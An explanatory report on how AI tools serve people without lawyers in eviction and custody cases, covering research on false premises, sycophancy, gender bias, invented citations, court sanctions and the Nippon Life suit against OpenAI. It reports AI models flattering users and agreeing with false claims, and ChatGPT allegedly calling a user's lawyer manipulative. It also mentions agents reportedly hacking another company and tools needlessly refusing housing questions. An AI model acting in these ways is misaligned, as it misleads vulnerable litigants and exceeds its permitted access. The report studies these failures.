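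The 2026 models still assume facts that users leave out. Zhang and colleagues report that when a simulated client gave short, evasive answers about a photograph published online, Kimi-K2.6 assumed the unanswered points favoured the client. A person who is ashamed or frightened may answer similarly.

### False legal premises

Many people start from a mistaken belief about the law. A Florida tenant might write, "My landlord won't fix the air conditioning, so I don't owe rent. How do I put that in my answer?" A model that accepts the premise will produce a confident, well-written answer to the court but may leave out Florida's rent-deposit rule, and the tenant could then lose the defence.

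Models vary widely in how often they accept false premises. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) included 51 questions with false assumptions about Islamic law. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro challenged 92% of them. GPT-5 and Grok-4 accepted between 18% and 25%, and GPT-OSS-120B, a model that anyone can download, accepted 86%. Small models that run on a user's own device may be especially risky. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) describes one that made up answers to 69% of 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about things that do not exist. It hardly ever refused answerable questions, so it was not generally cautious.

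Giving a model approved documents does not stop it from making unsupported claims. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested retrieval systems on European privacy law and a national civil code, using questions written by a legal expert. When the question contained a false premise, between 23% and 39% of the answers from systems using GPT-5 included at least one claim that the documents did not support, depending on the search method and body of law. An unsupported claim does not always mean that the model accepted the premise, and GPT-5 dates from 2025. Still, the results show why retrieval alone isn't enough. A search about withholding rent will find documents on the subject whether or not the tenant who is asking is allowed to withhold it.

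### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user whether or not the user is right. It arises partly because companies train models to produce answers that people rate highly. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) explains that this can reward agreement over truth.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared 11 models with human advisers. The models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. Users also trusted the sycophantic models more, so they are unlikely to notice the sycophancy or complain about it.

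A father whose former partner has brought the children back late three weekends in a row might write, "She is keeping my kids from me. Help me get full custody." A sycophantic model may describe the late returns as "a sustained pattern of interference" and draft a request for sole custody. He would feel supported, but the judge may see a parent who can't put up with ordinary problems. A more useful reply would include questions about how late she was, what reason she gave and whether he has ever been late himself.

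Agreement can also take less obvious forms. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists several, including leaving out an unwelcome concern, sounding as certain as the user does, and dropping a correct answer when the user objects without giving any new information. The model could tell the father nothing false and still fail to mention that judges often look at whether each parent supports the children's relationship with the other.

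*DLawBench* suggests that language models help angry users better than passive ones. Zhang and colleagues tested models with simulated clients, each played in four ways: cooperative, dependent, withdrawn and adversarial. Compared with cooperative clients, models did only a little worse with adversarial ones, who still provide information when they argue. They did considerably worse with dependent clients, who deferred to the lawyer and didn't know what mattered, and with withdrawn clients, who said little.

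However, the adversarial clients challenged the model, while the father is angry with his former partner and wants the model on his side. The experiment didn't test that kind of anger separately, but it does show that developers who test a tool only with talkative, reasonable users will overestimate how well it works.

### Bias about mothers and fathers

A model can also bring its own assumptions to a case. *Gender Bias in LLMs* (Harašta, Vašina et al., 2026) tested this with a made-up Czech divorce. Adam and Eve both work full-time and have two school-age children. Eve took parental leave when the children were small and now earns slightly less than Adam. The researchers gave one parent one of nine problems, including depression, heavy drinking, hitting the children and moving them to another city without consent. They then asked models what share of their time the children should spend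 with each parent under Czech law.

They repeated every combination 20 times with each of four models, and ran a second version that called the parents Parent1 and Parent2. Of 2,880 runs, 2,494 gave a usable answer. The table shows the average share of care the models gave the parent with the problem.

| Model | Adam | Eve | Parent1 (Adam's role) | Parent2 (Eve's role) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 31.4% | 35.4% | 32.8% | 31.8% |
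| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3% | 48.9% | 31.7% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.5% | 33.0% | 27.3% | 30.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 37.7% | 40.7% | 38.5% | 41.6% |

All four models gave Eve more time than Adam for the same problems. With Llama 3.3, the gap was just as large when the parents had no names, so something else in the story probably explains it, perhaps the parental leave. With the other three models, the gap was wider when the parents had names.

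When the problem was repeated violence against the other parent, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the violent parent 27% of the care if he was called Adam, about 30% if unnamed and 68% if she was called Eve. It is hard to believe that the model favoured a violent mother so strongly, so the result needs checking. The software may have recorded the other parent's share, which would be 68% if Eve had received 32%. This is only a guess, and the researchers generally did not keep the full answers needed to confirm it.

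Harašta and colleagues call their findings preliminary, ran no significance tests, and used models that were small or are now old. It is also hard to decide what an unbiased answer would look like. Czech courts gave mothers sole custody in 64.5% of cases in 2024, so a model that tried to predict a judge's decision might favour Eve. But the researchers asked what the division should be, and Czech law does not favour either sex. A father who gets a discouraging estimate may give up time with his children that a judge would have granted him.

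### Checking whether the law supports the answer

Good style doesn't show that a legal answer is right. Models that took an exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal scored zero for their use of legal provisions but did very well on style, according to *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025). Citations are weak evidence too, because a model can invent a case or cite a real case or statute that doesn't support its claim.

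Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, propose a stricter test, which they call legal warrant. They would check every claim that could change what the user does, such as a deadline or a right to stay in the home. The source for the claim must:

- exist
- support what the answer says
- apply to this place, court and type of case
- be in force on the relevant date
- have the legal status that the answer gives it, so that an agency's web page doesn't pass for a statute

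A language model can cite a real rule that doesn't apply to the user's case. For example, someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs might ask whether they have 30 days to appeal. A federal rule does set a 30-day limit, so an answer that cites it looks well supported, but the limit is 60 days when a federal agency is a party. The same mistake is easy to make in an eviction case, where the correct deadline in one state may be badly wrong in another.

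They also judge how the tool responds. It can answer, narrow the answer to what the law supports, ask for a missing fact, give a warning, correct a false premise or decline. Suppose a tenant whose landlord won't repair the heating asks how many days they have to file a claim. Answering "Generally 30 days" fails because the tenant hasn't said where they live. Refusing to discuss housing law also fails because the tool could safely explain how to request repairs. A good reply explains those steps and asks where the tenant lives and when they told the landlord about the heating.

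Some mistakes are more harmful than others, so the proposed error score weights each claim. The score is the total weight of the unsupported claims divided by the total weight of all the claims. For example, suppose an answer to a tenant contains three background statements that weigh 1 each and a deadline that weighs 5. If only the deadline is wrong, a simple count gives an error rate of 25%, while the weighted score is 5/8, or about 63%. The weighted score better reflects how much the mistake matters to the tenant, but somebody has to choose the weights.

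The proposal is sensible but largely untested. Taranukhin and Shwartz tried their labels on 18 answers they had written themselves, so they have no results for real models. They estimate that a set of 250 questions would take 125 to 250 hours of expert time. Alaska had trouble rechecking 91 answers, so most providers could probably do this only for deadlines and other high-risk claims.

### What a tool can do

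When key facts are buried in a long message, a tool can start by showing the user a short list of the dates, court papers and people in the message. The tenant with papers taped to the door can then check whether the list includes them. Having the key facts together also makes the model less likely to overlook them.

An AI tool should ask for missing facts before it answers, as Colorado's subcommittee recommends. Its software should always ask for the facts that decide a deadline, as a guided interview does, because even the best model in the simulated consultations missed many of the questions it should have asked. Putting every possible question into the model's instructions is less reliable. Yang and colleagues found that models could become up to 19% worse at following instructions as the list grew. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a short general instruction about when to hold back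 from answering helps but doesn't solve the problem.

Some users won't know the answer or won't want to give it. A tool can briefly explain why it is asking, accept "I don't know", and then set out what happens for each possible answer. It could tell the mother who wants to move to Ohio that she must first read any existing custody order, and where to get a copy if she has lost hers.

If the user's question rests on a false premise, the tool should correct it before offering any draft or list of steps. The Florida tenant needs to know about the rent deposit before getting help with the wording. Providers can collect the mistaken beliefs that local court staff hear most often and test the tool on them, phrased as tenants and parents would phrase them.

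A tool is less likely to be sycophantic if it separates what happened from what the user concludes. A father may have seen that "she returned the children 40 minutes late on three Sundays", but "she is keeping my kids from me" is his interpretation. The tool can ask what the other parent would say about those Sundays, and it should change its answer only if he provides a new fact or a good argument. Providers can test a tool by describing the same dispute to it twice, once as each parent. If it tells both that they have the stronger case, it is probably agreeing with whoever asks.

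## What has happened to people who used AI in their own cases?

People without lawyers bring many more cases in the American federal courts than they did before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and a growing share of court papers read as if AI wrote them. People who use AI do not seem to win more often. Around the world, judges have caught more than a thousand people without lawyers relying on invented material, usually court decisions that do not exist. Most seem to get a warning, but some have had to pay the other side's costs or have lost the chance to argue an appeal properly.

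The best figures come from federal civil courts. Those courts hear hardly any evictions, custody disputes or protective-order cases, so the figures are only indirect evidence about what happens to a tenant or a parent.

### More people bring cases

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million federal civil cases from the fiscal years 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. The share of plaintiffs (the people who start lawsuits) without a lawyer rose from 11.33% before ChatGPT's release to 16.94% after it, and was 22.30% in the last quarter of the period. Cases brought without a lawyer rose from an average of 4,152 a quarter to 6,423, while cases brought with one fell by only 3%.

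The timing suggests that AI played a part. The share had barely moved for about fifteen years, then climbed by about three percentage points a year. It didn't clearly jump at the release date, which makes sense if people took up the tools gradually. The rise remained when Cohen-Sasson allowed for the pandemic and for differences between courts and types of case. Still, other changes in those years, such as in the price of lawyers, could have contributed.

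Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found almost the same rise in more than 4.5 million federal cases, from a long-term average of 11% to 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. Most of the rise was in types of case that people had already often brought without a lawyer, such as civil rights claims and foreclosures. The share hardly changed in patent and securities cases.

Nearly all the extra self-represented litigants were plaintiffs. Cases with a self-represented plaintiff roughly doubled, from 19,705 a year to 39,167, while cases in which only the defendant had no lawyer fell from 4,650 to 3,896. Shah and Levy expect an even larger effect in state courts, where filing is cheaper and simpler. That is plausible for a parent who wants to start a custody case, but a tenant facing eviction is a defendant and doesn't decide whether to bring the case. Neither study looked at whether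 AI helps more tenants file an answer on time, which would be more useful to know.

State court records are scattered, unlike federal ones, which are in one national system. Colorado's figures, for example, show how many people have no lawyer, but not who used AI or how they fared. TechRound, a British business news site, reports that lawsuits filed by people without lawyers under the federal Fair Housing Act rose 69% in the first nine months of 2025. The figure is second-hand, and the Act covers housing discrimination, not ordinary evictions.

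### Complaints that read like AI

Both studies inferred AI use from the writing, because nobody asked these plaintiffs whether they had used it. Cohen-Sasson examined 12,842 complaints (the documents that start lawsuits) filed by people without lawyers in civil rights cases and a group of other cases under federal statutes. Cohen-Sasson ranked each complaint on three features that are more common in AI text: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Complaints with an average rank above the 75th percentile were flagged as likely AI writing.

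Some people write like this without help, and the test also flagged some complaints from before ChatGPT existed. Cohen-Sasson subtracted that earlier share. That left 13.9% of the complaints people had written freely and 4.3% of those on standard court forms, which have less room for AI text. The true share of people who used AI is probably higher, because the test would miss someone who used a chatbot for research and then wrote the complaint alone.

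The three features increasingly appeared together. Before ChatGPT, 2.08% of complaints ranked high on all three, compared with 8.31% afterwards. The share of flagged complaints also rose almost exactly in step with the number of ChatGPT users, but this is weaker evidence because any two things that grow steadily over the same three years will do that.

Shah and Levy ran 1,600 federal complaints, 200 from each year, through Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, 1% from 2023 and 18% from early 2026. The sample included complaints by lawyers, so the 18% is not the share of self-represented litigants who use AI.

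### Did AI help them win?

The table compares the freely written complaints in Cohen-Sasson's study that were filed after ChatGPT's release. The last three rows include only cases that had ended.

| | Likely AI writing | Other complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.01 | 4.40 |
| Plaintiff's first case in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
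| Judge dismissed the case | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Plaintiff won, where there was a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The likely AI complaints looked more like a lawyer's work, yet judges dismissed them more often. The difference in wins could easily be chance, because only 47 of the likely AI cases ended in a clear judgment, and three of those (6.4%) were wins.

People chose whether to use AI, and those who did may have had weaker claims, so the gap in dismissals doesn't show that AI harmed anyone's case. A chatbot makes it easy for people to file lawsuits they would otherwise have dropped after a lawyer turned them down. Cohen-Sasson suggests that sycophancy may encourage such filings.

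Timing may explain part of the gap too. Because AI use kept growing, the likely AI complaints tend to be newer. A new case has a result only if it ended quickly, and quick endings are often dismissals. The AI group could therefore have a higher dismissal rate even if AI made no difference. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that many recent cases are still open and that the results may change as those cases end.

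Shah and Levy avoid most of this problem by looking only at cases that were at least 180 days old and counting what happened in those first 180 days. They compare all self-represented cases before and after the arrival of AI. Among cases that ended within that time, dismissals rose from about 60% to 63%, settlements rose from 20% to 23%, and losses fell from 19% to 13%. Wins stayed below 1%. These figures combine people who used AI with people who didn't, so a benefit or harm to AI users might not show up in them. But they make it unlikely that AI has flooded the courts with cases much worse than the old ones.

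AI has probably made it easier for people without lawyers to start a federal case, but not much easier to win one. Self-represented plaintiffs lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017, before chatbots were widely used, according to a University of Chicago study cited in ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*.

One likely reason is that a federal complaint has to set out facts that make the claim plausible, and extra citations do little for that. A chatbot can easily produce citations, but the facts have to come from the user. Those facts probably matter even more in a protective-order hearing, where the legal question is usually simple. A petition that gives the date, the words of the threat and the name of a witness will help the judge more than a page of case law.

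AI also seems to be adding to everyone's paperwork. Shah and Levy counted the entries on each case's docket, the court's running list of filings, orders and hearings. In self-represented cases, the average number of entries in the first 180 days rose from 16.9 before AI to 23.3 in spring 2025. The number also rose in cases with lawyers. In a custody dispute, the other parent may have to read and answer the extra papers, perhaps also without a lawyer.

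### Clearer papers and more settlements

Braswell, a federal judge, often finds a litigant's argument easier to follow when AI helped write it, according to The Executive Brief's *AI is supercharging self-filed lawsuits, and courts are scrambling*. She also sees errors in some of these filings. Mach (2026), in *GenAI is changing how self-represented parties engage with Canada’s courts*, reports that Canadian judges find AI-assisted filings cleaner but longer, and have to spend more effort checking them.

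More people are also getting some kind of result. In Shah and Levy's data, settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. If AI helped some of those people file, they may have received something they otherwise wouldn't have. But a settlement can be a fair payment or a token sum accepted by someone too worn out to continue, and the court records don't show which. Cohen-Sasson similarly points out that if more people file and the win rate stays the same, more people win judgments.

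It is less clear whether the poorest people benefit. Federal courts waive the filing fee for people who can't afford it, and the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9% after ChatGPT's release. People with a waiver were about as likely as others to file a complaint that read as if AI had written it.

### Court decisions that do not exist

Lawyers cite earlier court decisions to support their arguments, and language models sometimes invent such decisions. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in France, keeps a public database of rulings in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. The database includes a few rulings where nobody confirmed that AI was involved. He had found 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

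Self-represented litigants account for most of them. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted self-represented litigants in 885 of the database's 1,492 American entries (59%) in October. Law360 Canada attributes the invented cases in 87 of 111 Canadian decisions (78%) to self-represented litigants. Lee (2026) reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that a separate British list had 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October.

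These numbers can't show how often AI users file fake citations, because nobody knows how many court filings are AI-assisted or how many fakes go unnoticed. Someone has to look up a case to find out it isn't real. In one federal case in Connecticut, a lawyer cited invented decisions against an opponent who had no lawyer. The judge remarked that no adversary was able to point them out, and the court had to investigate them itself. In many family and protective-order cases neither side has a lawyer, so fakes there may often go unnoticed.

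The problem may be shrinking. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models for the decline and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. The latest figures will probably rise as he finds more rulings, but a drop in cases while AI use is growing rapidly is good news.

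A better model can still misuse a real case. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes AI tools that cite real decisions for points they don't make or rely on decisions that a higher court has set aside. A self-represented litigant will find these mistakes much harder to spot than an invented case, because looking up the citation will turn up a genuine ruling, which may be forty pages long, instead of nothing.

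Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford calls it a scandal that free and low-cost tools have failed so many self-represented litigants (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### How judges respond

Courts usually give self-represented litigants a warning or no penalty for citing a fake case. In a run of twenty American entries involving such litigants in Charlotin's database from November 2025, nearly all from federal courts, ten record a warning and only one records a fine. That fine was $100, in a case against an insurance company, and the judge also struck the filing. Even without a penalty, the litigant loses any argument the fake case was meant to support.

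Judges are often lenient with people who made an honest mistake. An English mother who represented herself in a dispute over arrangements for her child cited legal authorities in her written argument that did not exist or were irrelevant. An earlier document, arguing that the judge should step aside, also contained invented citations. She accepted that she had used AI. *London court absolves mother after AI use* (Law Society Gazette, 2025) reports that the Court of Appeal cleared her of any intention to mislead. Lord Justice Baker found it "entirely understandable" that people in her position turn to AI, but said that everyone, with or without a lawyer, must make sure the cases they cite are real and support the point.

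California's appeal courts have moved from a warning to a penalty. In March 2026, one court's published opinion in *Sheerer v. Panas* extended its warnings about AI citations to people without lawyers. The court did not punish the man who had filed the AI citations, according to *Sanctions*, a post on a blog about legal fees.

In August, in *Varma v. The Bank of New York Mellon*, a different division of the state's Court of Appeal ordered a married couple to pay their opponents' legal fees for the whole appeal, and sent the case back to the trial court to set the amount. California Courts Newsroom's *C.A. Says Pro Pers Must Pay Sanctions for Fake AI-Generated Citations* (2026) says the couple had relied on non-existent authorities and fabricated quotes. They admitted the errors and apologised, but *Appeal Sanctions*, on the same blog, says they also damaged their credibility by making contradictory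 statements. The decision is unpublished, so it has little weight as a precedent, but it shows the risk of misleading a judge about where a citation came from.

Litigants can also lose the chance to have a court consider their arguments in full. In October 2026, Nebraska's Supreme Court struck the brief of a man appealing a contempt order in his divorce case because it contained fictitious citations from AI. AI Incident Database's *Pro se litigants* explains that the court then checked the order only for obvious errors and upheld it. The same database describes an Arizona probate appeal in which six of a man's eight citations were deficient and the court found that he had made no effort to check them. He had to pay the portion of his sister's legal fees spent on dealing with the false citations.

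Correcting a mistake early seems to help. In a federal case in South Dakota, the plaintiffs filed a notice of corrected citations after their opponents found fake ones, and the judge only warned them. In Minnesota, a man suing a bank admitted using an AI drafting tool and apologised. The judge dismissed his complaint but cited the apology as one reason not to punish him for the fake citations as well.

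However, the correction has to be complete. Vaquill describes an Oregon case in which lawyers deleted the invented decisions but kept the statements of law they had supposedly established. The judge called it a cover-up. Lawyers face stricter standards than people without lawyers, but a tenant could easily do the same by asking a chatbot to "remove the fake cases" and filing what is left.

Citing a non-existent case again after a warning ought to count against someone, since they can no longer say they didn't know, but there is little evidence on this for self-represented litigants. One man in a federal case in Michigan relied on a non-existent case that someone had already flagged in the same proceedings, and Charlotin's entry lists no penalty. A judge who is also deciding which parent to believe may not be so lenient.

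Some courts are also changing their rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new rule, apparently in Florida, requiring filers to verify that the legal authorities in their filings "exist and are accurately cited". The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered requiring people to certify their use of AI, but decided against it. Law360 Canada argues that disclosing AI use isn't the same as checking the result. A litigant can honestly declare that ChatGPT helped with a brief and still cite invented cases in it. A rule that requires checking addresses the problem more directly, and it also covers fake cases copied from websites.

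### What a tool should check before a user files a citation

A tool should first check whether the document needs any case law. A tenant's answer or a protective-order petition on a court form mostly needs facts, and an unnecessary citation could be wrong. If the user needs a legal source, the relevant statute or court rule is often easier to verify than a court decision.

Taranukhin and Shwartz's test of legal warrant also suits citations in a draft. For each court decision, the tool should:

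1. find it in a database of real decisions and check that the name, court and year match
2. search its text for every quotation, word for word
3. show the user the passage that supports the point, beside the sentence that relies on it
4. check that the decision applies in the user's state and type of case
5. check that no later decision or change in the law has overturned it

The first two checks need ordinary software and a good collection of decisions. The model can't reliably check its own citations, because it may repeat the mistake. Tools built for lawyers need checking too. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in retrieval systems for legal research. Those systems are now old, but the result is a good reason to keep the check separate from the model.

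Free Law Project, the nonprofit behind the Litigant Portal, offers a free citation lookup on its website CourtListener. It checks one citation at a time, according to Hicks, who writes for the group. If someone pastes in a whole brief, it looks up only the first citation, and the user could wrongly think that all of them had passed. Developers can use another version that checks every citation in a document against more than 18 million in the collection. No collection is complete, so a missing decision isn't always fake. An AI tool should tell the user that it could not find the case and leave it out of the draft unless someone finds a copy from the court.

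The third and fourth checks require judgment. A model can pick out the passage but may misread it, for example by quoting the losing side's argument as if the judge had agreed with it. Showing the passage at least lets the user notice when a case isn't relevant, such as a case about a shop lease cited in a dispute over a broken boiler in a flat.

The fifth check is hard to do for free. Citators track whether later courts have overturned or weakened a decision, but the commercial ones require paid subscriptions, and Free Law Project is still building and testing a free one. Until a court-help tool has access to a citator, it should use only decisions that a lawyer has recently reviewed, or leave case law out.

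If the user edits the draft or asks the model for a new version, the software should run the checks again. A model asked only to shorten a paragraph can change a quotation or a date.

Users should be able to run the same checks on the other side's papers. In a California dispute over who would get the family dog after a divorce, one side's lawyer cited non-existent cases. The other side's lawyer didn't notice and gave the judge a draft order that cited them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026) reports that, because of this, the second lawyer's client lost the right to challenge the decision on appeal. A parent without a lawyer would probably miss fake cases too. If the tool can't find a cited case, it should say so cautiously, because wrongly accusing the other parent's lawyer could damage the user's credibility.

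If a user discovers a fake citation after filing it, the tool can help draft a short correction that identifies the citation, withdraws any argument that depended on it and explains truthfully how the mistake happened. If the judge has asked for an explanation, the tool should show the deadline for replying and urge the user to get help from a lawyer or the court's self-help staff. If a chatbot made up the citation, the tool shouldn't suggest calling it a typing error.

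## When does an AI tool break the rules on practising law without a licence?

Most American states regard drafting someone else's court papers and telling them which defence to use as a lawyer's work. A chatbot does the same for anyone who asks, but no American court seems to have decided whether the company that provides it is breaking the law. The legal risk is lowest when a tool gives everyone the same information, and grows as its answers become more specific to one person's case. That risk falls mainly on the tool's provider, because a tenant who uses a chatbot in her own eviction case is not practising law without a licence.

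### What the rules forbid

Unauthorized practice of law (UPL) means doing work that the law reserves for licensed lawyers without being one. Every American state restricts this work to some degree. *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) gives the usual reasons: to protect the public from incompetent advice and to preserve the integrity of the legal system. People who get bad legal advice often can't tell until they have lost the case.

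The rules also protect lawyers from competition. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes how some states once let almost anyone represent other people in court. Indiana's 1851 constitution extended the right to every voter. Later in the century, companies began doing legal work without lawyers, and in 1917 Illinois banned corporations from providing legal services. According to *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* (Bayles, 2026), Stanford law professor David Engstrom thinks licensing protects consumers but can also prop up lawyers' earnings.

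States define the practice of law differently. The Illinois Supreme Court's definition, from 1933, covers preparing court papers and "all advice to clients" on legal matters. New York's highest court focuses on advice "directed to particular clients". Under the New York definition, a web page about eviction deadlines is not legal practice, but telling a neighbour which defences to tick on his form may be. In New York, the attorney general can sue people who practise law without a licence, and courts can punish them for contempt or a crime.

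The rules on practising law without a licence exempt people who represent themselves, but not those who help them. Kalish points out that a friend who gave someone the kind of help ChatGPT gives would clearly be breaking the rules. So a tenant can ask ChatGPT about her own eviction and file the answer it drafts, but she may be practising law without a licence if she uses it to choose a neighbour's defences and write his answer. Some states make an exception for advocates who help victims of domestic violence fill in court forms.

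### Books, forms and software

Courts dealt with similar questions long before chatbots. In 1967, New York's highest court held that publishing a self-help book about estates was not practising law, even though the book included sample forms and advice on filling them in. The author wrote for any reader, not for a particular client.

In 1978, Florida's Supreme Court ruled on the case of Marilyn Brumbaugh, a secretary who prepared divorce papers for people without lawyers. The court let her sell blank forms and type in what her customers had written, but barred her from answering questions about which forms they needed, how best to fill them in, where to file them or how to present evidence at the hearing. Most court-help tools exist to answer at least some of those questions, so the case shows how much a strict reading of the rules can forbid. Florida has since relaxed its rules for forms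 that its Supreme Court has approved.

Software made the distinction harder to draw. In 1999, a federal judge in Texas ruled that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that asked users questions and filled in legal forms, counted as practising law. Within months, the state legislature changed the law, which now exempts books, forms and software from the definition of legal practice if they carry a clear statement that they are no substitute for a lawyer's advice. An appeals court then set the ruling aside.

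A federal judge in Missouri took a stricter view in *Janson v. LegalZoom* in 2011. LegalZoom's customers answered questions online, its software put their answers into a document, and employees who were not lawyers checked it. The judge let customers go ahead with a claim that this was unauthorized practice. The judge wrote that using a computer program in place of pen and paper "does not change the essence of the transaction". The parties settled, so no jury decided the claim.

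Courts have generally left publishers alone but objected when someone chose or adapted a document for one customer. A chatbot fits neither description well, because no human deals with the user, yet the answer is about that user's own case.

### The insurance case against OpenAI

A disability insurance case in federal court in Chicago may settle some of this. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) sued OpenAI on 4 March 2026 over the help ChatGPT gave Graciela Dela Torre. Most of what follows comes from the insurer's complaint, so it is one side's account.

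Dela Torre had disability insurance through her employer. The insurer, Nippon, began paying her benefits in August 2019 and stopped in November 2021 because it no longer considered her disabled. She hired lawyers and sued. In January 2024 she accepted a payment in return for giving up all her claims, and the court dismissed the case "with prejudice", so she could not bring it again.

On 3 January 2025 Dela Torre wrote to her lawyer that the settlement seemed to rest on errors and missing documents, and that she wanted to challenge it. He replied that she had signed a release and that the case could not be reopened. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her (manipulating her into doubting her own judgement). ChatGPT allegedly concluded that he was, and described his reply as dismissing her perspective and deflecting responsibility.

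She then fired her lawyers and asked ChatGPT how to reopen the case. It suggested arguments under Rule 60(b), which allows federal courts to reopen a case on a few narrow grounds. One argument was that her lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page. ChatGPT drafted the motion, and she filed it on 22 January. The judge denied it three weeks later, finding that she had simply changed her mind about the settlement.

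The complaint lists her other filings, though news reports give various totals. After the motion to reopen, she filed 21 motions, eight notices and statements, and a subpoena in the old case. In February 2025 she sued two other companies, and a month later she added Nippon to that case. In that second case, she filed 44 motions and similar papers and 14 requests for judicial notice, which ask a judge to accept a fact without proof. One document is listed in both cases, so the total is 87. Nippon alleges that ChatGPT wrote or helped write all of them.

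One filing cited a 2013 decision called *Carr v. Gateway*. Nippon's lawyers couldn't find it, but ChatGPT gave them the same false citation when they asked about the case. Bayles did find a real case of that name, but the Illinois Supreme Court decided it in 2011 and it concerned a different kind of claim.

Nippon makes three claims against OpenAI.

| Claim | What Nippon says OpenAI did | OpenAI's main answer |
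|---|---|---|
| Interference with a contract | Knew about the settlement and intentionally led Dela Torre to break it | ChatGPT cannot know or intend anything |
| Abuse of process, which means using court procedures for an improper purpose | Helped her use the courts to take revenge on Nippon | ChatGPT cannot know or intend anything, and her own judge could deal with improper arguments |
| Unlicensed practice of law | Gave legal advice and drafted court papers without a licence | ChatGPT is not a person and does not practise law |

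The insurer wants $300,000 for its legal costs and $10 million in punitive damages. It also wants the court to bar OpenAI from giving Dela Torre any more legal help and from practising law in Illinois.

### OpenAI's motion and Nippon's reply

On 15 May 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* quotes the company's argument that ChatGPT "neither has nor uses any degree of legal knowledge or skill". OpenAI also called ChatGPT a helpful research aid that improves access to justice, and argued that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use it to do so. Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) summarises the motion as arguing that Nippon should direct its complaint at people who misuse the chatbot.

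Kalish thinks OpenAI contradicts itself by praising ChatGPT's legal help while denying that ChatGPT can give legal advice. The two claims could both be true, because a book can also help a reader without knowing anything. But unlike a book, ChatGPT can read a letter from the user's lawyer and comment on it.

Nippon replied that OpenAI is responsible for its tool, that the way OpenAI trained the model shows an intent to interfere, and that OpenAI knew about the chats because it monitors them. Nippon also cited OpenAI's report of an incident in which its AI agents hacked into another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had described the agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal and as acting on what they knew. Nippon says this contradicts OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a program that merely predicts words.

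The interference claim looks weak on Nippon's own account. Dela Torre had already told her lawyer that she wanted to challenge the settlement when she asked ChatGPT about his reply, so the idea was hers. Automated monitoring also doesn't mean that anyone at OpenAI knew about her settlement. Nippon has a better argument that ChatGPT made a hopeless challenge much easier to pursue, but helping her pursue it isn't the same as intentionally persuading her to do so.

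The UPL claim is also odd because UPL rules exist mainly to protect the person who receives advice, but here that person's opponent is suing. Dela Torre defended ChatGPT in a court filing as a tool for people like her, and she will lose the help she chose if Nippon wins everything it asks for.

Nippon may also have sued under the wrong law. It relies on the Illinois Attorney Act, which dates from the mid-1800s and was written to cover unlicensed individuals. Kalish considers the state's 1917 ban on corporations practising law the obvious choice, but Nippon didn't plead it. A judge could therefore reject the claim on grounds specific to the older Act without deciding whether an AI company can practise law. The motion to dismiss was still pending on 9 October 2026, and there has been no news of a ruling since.

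### Does the tool practise law?

The simplest argument against AI companies is that a person would need a licence to do the same work. Brad Wendel, who teaches legal ethics at Cornell, told Bayles that drafting court papers and giving legal advice are clearly the practice of law when a person does them. The LegalZoom ruling suggests that using a machine doesn't necessarily change this.

Pierga supports the argument with *Togstad*, a 1980 Minnesota decision. The court held that a person becomes a lawyer's client by seeking and receiving legal advice in circumstances where a reasonable person would rely on it. Dela Torre did rely on ChatGPT's answers about her own case. But the *Togstad* test is used to decide whether someone who is already a lawyer owed a person a lawyer's duties, so it is more useful for explaining why personal advice is risky than for explaining who needs a licence.

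OpenAI's reply that ChatGPT is not a person doesn't fully answer the argument either, because OpenAI is the defendant and companies can break the rules on unauthorised practice of law. It is harder to decide which answers count as practising law. In *Designed to Cross*, a March 2026 Stanford Law School blog post, the lawyer Eran Kahana says an AI tool crosses the line when it gives a legal conclusion tailored to a user's situation. He believes ChatGPT did this when it told Dela Torre that her lawyer's advice was wrong.

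According to the complaint, however, ChatGPT judged the letter's tone and called it manipulative, which is closer to bad relationship advice than to a legal conclusion. The answer was harmful because it agreed with an upset user and turned her against the one person who had told her the truth. A tool could do the same harm without breaking any rule on the unauthorised practice of law.

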